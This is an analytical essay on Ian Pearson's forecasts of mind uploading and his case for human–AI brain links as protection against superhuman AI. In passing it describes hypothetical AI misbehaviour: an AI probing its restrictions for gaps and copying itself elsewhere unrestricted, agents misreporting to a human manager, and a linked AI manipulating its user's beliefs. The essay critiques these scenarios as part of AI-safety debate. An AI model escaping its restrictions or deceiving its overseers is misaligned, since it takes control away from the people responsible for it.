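Pearson's best-known forecast is that a mind could outlive its body. "If you're rich enough then by 2050 it's feasible," he said in May 2005, in an interview reported in The Daily Star's *Death could be a thing of past by 2050*. He said poorer people would have to wait until 2075 or 2080. Three months later, he and Neild gave 2075 as the earliest date for an "immortality chip" that would let people move into cyberspace. The two forecasts conflict unless downloading a mind and moving into cyberspace are different things.

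In the BT essay, Pearson has people copy their minds into a machine as a backup in case of accident. By 2018 he no longer thought a copy was necessary. Robotics & Automation News (2018) quotes his prediction that by about 2050 a person would have "99 per cent" of their mind running on outside computers. He expected the brain to die with the body, but the mind would already have spread to those computers.

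For the brain to make up 1% of the total, the outside computers would need 99 times its capacity. But capacity is a poor measure of what makes someone a particular person. If the computers held an encyclopaedia and did the calculations, while the brain kept the childhood memories, affections and fears, the person would be gone when the brain died. For the person to survive, the computers would have to take over the memories and character as well, which is still copying, even if it is done gradually.

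One thought experiment suggests how a mind might move to a computer. Surgeons cut the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain and reconnect it through a computer. The computer passes the signals on, learns to predict them and begins to add its own. As the brain ages, the computer takes over each failing function until it performs them all. But the signals between the halves might not contain everything that each half stores. A memory the person never recalled during those years might never cross the bundle, so the computer could not learn it.

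Today's implants are far from this. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. It records when nearby cells fire, but long-term memories seem to depend largely on the connections between cells and their strength. The John Templeton Foundation's *Human 3.0* puts the number of connections at about 100 trillion.

Researchers map those connections by slicing dead tissue and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another group built a simple simulation from this wiring and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone can reveal a lot about what a brain does. But the simulation treated the neurons as nearly identical and didn't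 learn, so it was not a copy of that fly's mind.

The human brain is much larger. Also in 2024, researchers from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping it at the same resolution would take about 1.7 trillion gigabytes. Storage may become cheap enough by 2050. But this method destroys the tissue, so it could make a backup only after death, and it can't move a living mind gradually into a computer, which is what Pearson pictures.

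### Would the backup be the same person?

Even a perfect copy of a brain might not let someone survive death. NeuroLogica Blog's *Digital Immortality* says that without continuity, "you die and a mental doppelganger takes your place". Suppose a machine copied someone's brain without harming them. The original person would still be there, with the same reasons to fear death, and the copy's good health would be little comfort. Killing the original a moment later doesn't seem to turn the copy into that person.

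Pearson's gradual version partly answers this, because there is no moment when one mind stops and another starts, but duplication is still a problem. In posts quoted in VRROOM's *In 2050, We Will Attend Our Own Funerals*, he warns that a cloud company could replicate a mind and use the copies to run household robots, each believing it was once the same person. If two copies continue one original equally well, they can't both be that person, because they are not each other, and choosing one would be arbitrary. So a smooth transition doesn't seem to guarantee survival.

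People who think a mind is its pattern reply that the material never mattered. The body replaces most of its atoms over the years, and nobody thinks a person dies as a result. Its organisation persists, and a computer with the same organisation would have the same memories, plans and character. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued that people should care about psychological connections rather than strict identity. If someone in the future has the right connections to a person living now, that is about as good as ordinary survival, even if there are two such people.

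Parfit's argument handles duplication better than Pearson's because it doesn't require deciding which copy is the original. But accepting it means giving up the ordinary belief that there is always a fact about whether one will survive. People who can't give up that belief have good reason to see a backup as something they leave to their family rather than a way to avoid dying.

A more basic objection is that a computer could not have a mind. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, whom VRROOM also quotes, says that "the brain is not computable" and that no number of chips will create consciousness. If he is right, a backup might talk like the dead person without experiencing anything. But he gives no argument in the quotation, and the success of the fly simulation is some evidence against his claim that brains can't be computed. No experiment has settled the separate question of whether a simulation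 would be conscious.

### Who would get to live on

Pearson has brought forward his dates for poorer people. In a February 2018 interview, reprinted in Fox News' *Want to live forever*, he still gave about 2050 for the rich, but expected people on ordinary incomes to afford it in the 2060s and people in poor countries by 2070. He thought the price would fall from millions of pounds to hundreds in 10 to 20 years. A fall from £1 million to £100 over 20 years would require the price to halve every 18 months. Computer chip prices have fallen at about that rate for long periods, but the prices of surgery and robot bodies have not.

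Electronic immortality would also have running costs. Pearson said in One Giant Leap's *Will We Become Immortal Androids?* (2021) that it would end if someone switched off the servers. A dead person would therefore need an income, a generous family or a state that paid the bill. He has suggested that Britain's National Health Service might provide a basic place on a network and the use of an android. People could hire an android "just like a hire car" or share one. He told Maxim that a person without a share in one would be "a brain in a jar in a big call center".

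He also wants limits on the rich. Someone whose mind was online could copy it many times, and if everyone in Britain had ten bodies, the country would have about 600 million people. He would allow no more than two or three bodies each. It is unclear how a government would enforce this limit if the servers were abroad.

Pearson also warned in a 2018 blog post, covered in Fox News' *Eternal life on the horizon?*, that a company's terms and conditions might give it rights over the minds it stored, leaving a person "stuck forever as just a corporate asset". The poorest customers would be most at risk, because they would be the most likely to accept cheap storage in exchange for work. By 2021 he thought governments might ban the technology, and he did not expect the transition to be peaceful between people who wanted it and people who did not.

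## The argument that people must merge with AI to keep pace

Pearson also thinks people will need brain links to stay safe from AI. He made the case on 13 February 2018, on a panel at the World Government Summit in Dubai. Kharpal, in *AI will be ‘billions of times’ smarter than humans*, quotes the main part of it, which has four steps:

1. AI could become "billions of times smarter" than people.
2. People therefore need some means of keeping up with it.
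3. Linking AI to a person's brain would give that person the same IQ as the computer.
4. So it isn't safe to develop superhuman computers until the link exists, and even then they must not get far ahead.

The first step's claim of an IQ billions of times higher has no clear meaning, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. But Pearson only needs the weaker claim that AI could beat people at most of the things that give someone power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.

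Pearson explained the danger behind the second step a few weeks later in an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Nano Tech Inside Human Brain Can Make it Billion Times Smarter* (2018). An AI might wish people no harm, he said, but consider them irrelevant and run a physics experiment that happened to kill them all. It might also develop motives of its own and come to see people as a threat.

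Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from these steps alone. A link might keep people safe, but so might something else, such as building AI that reliably does what they want. Pearson also needs the premise that only a link would be enough.

### Why Pearson wants the link first

Pearson had argued for that premise three years earlier in *Benign AI*, a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog in February 2015. He compares a conscious AI to a child who may reject the good values its parents teach. Developers could restrict the AI, but he expects it to notice the restrictions and look for gaps in the code, perhaps making an unrestricted copy of itself elsewhere. Any smarter successors it designed would be even harder to contain.

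Pearson therefore argues that people should have a "big stick", a full direct brain link, before they build strong AI. If they could think at the level of their AIs, he thinks, they would have a good chance in any fight.

Pearson expected the link in 2040–2045 "or even later" and advised against building superhuman AI until after 2050. The second date depends on the first rather than on when AI would become safe by itself, so if the link comes late, the safe date moves back too.

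Much of the post depends on whether an AI is conscious. Pearson says that an AI without consciousness has no free will, so its owners can easily keep it within limits, and that ordinary laws and weapons can deal with people who misuse it. But a program can do serious unintended harm without being conscious. In 2012, faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. An AI also would not have to be conscious to run the fatal physics experiment.

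This matters because Pearson (2018) argues in *Biomimetic insights for machine consciousness* that no digital neural network, the kind of AI in use today, can ever be conscious. He thinks consciousness needs feedback loops that let a system sense its own sensing, probably in analogue hardware. If he is right, and only conscious AI is dangerous, nobody needs a brain link to be safe from today's AI, however capable it becomes. If capability is enough to make AI dangerous, his argument for merging covers today's systems, but his points about free will add little to it. The second reading is more plausible and fits the Dubai remarks better.

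### Could anyone hold AI back until 2050?

Pearson once expected superhuman AI much sooner. In 2005, TerraDaily quoted his view that a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence was possible before 2020. According to Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future*, he thought such computers would have emotions, and imagined one on an aircraft that was more terrified of crashing than the passengers were. At the time, BT's list put the full brain link in the 2020s, so people might have waited only a few years for the protection it offered. By 2015 he had moved the link to the 2040s. If both the 2005 AI forecast and the later link date had been right, people would have lived with superhuman AI for more than twenty years before getting the link.

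Experts still disagree about whether any computer is conscious, and they have no agreed test to settle the question. Landymore (2026) reports in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now thinks AI is conscious. Under Pearson's 2018 theory, Hinton must be wrong because today's systems are digital.

Pearson also argues, in a podcast introduced by Emerj's *Emerging Tech “Hype Bubbles” vs Real Influence*, that creating smarter-than-human AI may be much easier than enhancing the brain. That seems right, because programmers can copy a program, change it and test it again the same day, while a new brain implant needs surgery, clinical trials and years of follow-up. But it is a problem for his policy. If smarter-than-human AI is easier to build than the brain enhancements meant to protect people from it, the enhancements will come first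 only if somebody holds AI back for decades.

Pearson has doubted that laws can do this, since a teenager might spread new software before anyone had debated a law. The most capable AI is easier to police than a teenager's program, because it needs huge data centres that are hard to hide. Rivalry between governments and companies is a bigger obstacle. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) wants people to refrain from building such machines unless someone can show that they are stable and obedient, but he concedes that they would give their makers immense power and that the logic of arms races would be hard to resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spoke at the same Dubai summit as Pearson, said governments could do little at that point to control superintelligence, according to Saudi Gazette's *The Future of superintelligence Is far from Clear, says futurist* (2018).

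If governments did manage to enforce a ban until 2050, they would show that people can control AI development without brain links. They could use the time to find other ways to make AI safe, or extend the ban. Pearson could reply that a ban is easier to keep for thirty years than forever, and that the link would give it an end date. That's a fair reply, but the link would then be one of several things people might do with the time, and they would rely on the ban for protection until then.

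### Would a linked person think as fast as the AI?

In the third step of his argument, Pearson equates access to a computer's intelligence with having that intelligence. Someone with a calculator can get the answer to a long division instantly, but their own thinking is no faster. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that sending more data into the brain would do little to speed up thought unless the parts that make sense of the data also improved. Those parts make up most of the brain. Replacing them would require building a human-level AI, and anyone who could do that could run it outside the skull, without surgery.

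Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but think and act at only about 10. The estimate covers tasks as different as typing, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded. A faster connection would not help much if the brain is the slow part.

Pearson has a reply, because he imagines replicating the brain as well as connecting it to a computer. He told Sputnik that nanotechnology could connect to every synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) and build a replica of the brain outside the head. People could make the replica millions or billions of times smarter, and it would act as an extension of their own minds. He had told Maxim in 2016 that such a replica would run far faster than a brain and have far more memory. The fast thinking would then happen in the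 replica, and the person would keep up as long as the replica's thoughts counted as their own. But the replica would itself be a superhuman computer, so building it would carry the risk that the link is supposed to remove.

The biological brain could also hold the pair back. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of a job has to run at the old speed and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). If the brain still does 1% of the work and the computer does the rest a billion times faster, the pair is only about 100 times faster than the brain alone. An AI that did all the work itself at the computer's speed would be about ten million times faster than the pair.

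Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A person watching one agent at a time for 16 hours a day would need about 150 years to see all 880,000 agent-hours of work. Someone who followed the work live at 10 bits per second, without sleeping, could take in about 3.2 million bits, or 317 bits per agent. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so that is about 50 words on each agent's work.

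The manager of a large organisation reads summaries, sets goals and steps in when something looks wrong, rather than watching everyone. A linked person could do the same, which would make *f* tiny. This is the best reply to the speed problem, but it only works if the agents report honestly and do as the manager intends. It would also be too slow for some decisions. The futurist David Wood makes a similar point on dw2blog about AI that only advises people. He argues that some decisions need faster responses than "slow-brained humans" can give, so AI that can act directly will be more effective.

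### Whose side would the linked AI be on?

Pearson's "big stick" is a plan for matching AI's strength, but it doesn't specify what aims the linked AI would have. If that AI has its own aims, connecting it to someone's brain gives it a new way to influence that person. A device that writes to neurons might change what its user notices, believes or wants, and the user might not be able to tell. Hackers could do the same, with far worse results than the attacks on smart make-up that Pearson feared.

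A link that only read from the brain would be safer. It would let people give orders faster, but it wouldn't raise their intelligence to the computer's level, which is what Pearson requires.

He could also say that the AI in the link would be a tool with no aims, like the unconscious systems he considers easy to control. But if engineers can build a tool that is as capable as a hostile AI and reliably obeys its user, they have solved most of the safety problem. The user could ask it questions through a screen. A brain link might make the tool more convenient, but most of the protection would come from its obedience.

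### Musk, Altman and Merge Labs

OpenAI co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both argued for merging and backed companies that work on it. Kharpal notes that Musk told the Dubai summit, a year before Pearson spoke there, that people must merge with machines to stay relevant. He was most concerned about bandwidth, because people output information very slowly, by typing or talking, while computers exchange it much faster. His company Neuralink is meant to speed up that output. So far its best users have only reached the speed of an ordinary hand, which is far slower than AI. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could just use a telephone, since they predict his brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second.

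Altman set out his case in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that superhuman AI and brain–machine interfaces are both going to happen unless people destroy themselves first. He expects two species that want the same thing to come into conflict if only one can have it, so he prefers to make people and AI a single team. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, he said most guesses for the date of a merge fall between 2025 and 2075. He defines a merge broadly enough to include both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot.

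That definition makes a merge easy to achieve, but a person with a chatbot friend has none of the extra intelligence that Pearson thinks people will need. Joining two minds also doesn't guarantee that they want the same things. People and AI would become one team only if the AI shared people's aims, and Pearson's link doesn't ensure that either.

Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly on 15 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites press figures of $252 million and $250 million for the company's first funding round and names Bain Capital and the games billionaire Gabe Newell among the reported investors. The round valued the company at roughly $850 million, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. OpenAI, which Altman runs, also invested, though OpenAI's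 *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says he co-founded the company in a personal capacity.

Bowden (2026) explains in *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* that Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and without invasive surgery. Pearson would probably approve, since he also rejected opening the skull. But OpenAI describes the benefits as better ways to communicate, learn and use AI, not as protection against it. Altman and Musk share Pearson's interest in the link, but neither has followed his advice to build it first. OpenAI is developing more capable AI without waiting for Merge Labs to succeed, and Musk has an AI business alongside Neuralink.

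### Would the people who merged still be people?

Some critics think merging with AI would cause the loss it is meant to prevent. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of our species, and The Nation (2026) makes a similar criticism. Pearson comes close to agreeing. He told Sputnik that "old fashioned humans" might be unable to compete, that everyone might have to take an upgrade, and that humans as we know them might become extinct, "maybe even voluntarily".

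In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts whether a person would survive upgrading their brain with AI, a doubt others raise about mind backups. Someone who adds AI to their brain, or replaces parts of it, may at some point stop being the person who wanted the improvement.

The usual reply is to go slowly, as with Pearson's gradual backup. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes upgrading an implant in small steps so that the new consciousness still feels like the person's own. But that feeling is weak evidence that the person has survived, because a machine with a copy of their memories would report it too.

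How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the merge. If the goal is for descendants of humans to stay in charge, a merge might achieve it even if they were very unlike us. A recent essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional takes this approach, predicting that a faster fusion of people and machines will help humanity keep its grasp on the world. If the goal is to protect the people alive now, the objection is much more serious, because those who refused the link or couldn't afford it would face both superhuman AI and people with superhuman abilities.

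### Capable AI came before the link

Neild and Pearson's 2005 list contains dozens of forecasts about AI, and enough time has passed to judge many of them.

| Forecast | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of people can't tell a chatbot from a person | 2006–2010 | Nearly true of short text chats, about 15 years late |
| AI passes A level, the English school-leaving exam | 2011–2015 | AI could pass exams at this level by about 2023 |
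| Machines write most software | 2013–2017 | True at the leading AI companies, about a decade late |
| People notice AI as a cause of redundancy | 2013–2017 | Roughly on time as a worry, later as a cause of actual job losses |
| An electronic life form gets basic rights | 2016–2020 | No, apart from publicity gestures |
| An AI sits in parliament | 2016–2020 | No |
| AI gains a PhD | 2020s | No degree, but AI has produced research well beyond that level |
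| AI wins a Nobel Prize | 2020s | No, though people have won one for building AI |

The forecasts about ability have held up best. Most were too early, some by more than a decade, but AI has now done the main things they describe. In a 2025 experiment at UC San Diego, people who chatted with a person and with the model GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The forecasts that gave AI a place in law or politics have done much worse. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, but as a stunt at an investment conference. An AI can't sit in parliament unless a country changes its laws, but it needs no such permission to learn to pass an exam.

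The same list dated both a full direct brain link and an AI earning a PhD to the 2020s. AI agents have since solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, while brain implants still only help a few dozen patients to use a computer or speak. AI isn't yet far better than people at most mental work, so Pearson's condition for danger may not have been met. But AI is much closer to that point than the link is to giving anyone a computer's intelligence. Anyone who shares Pearson's fear of superhuman AI will therefore have to depend, at least for some years, on controlling the AI itself, which he did not expect to work.
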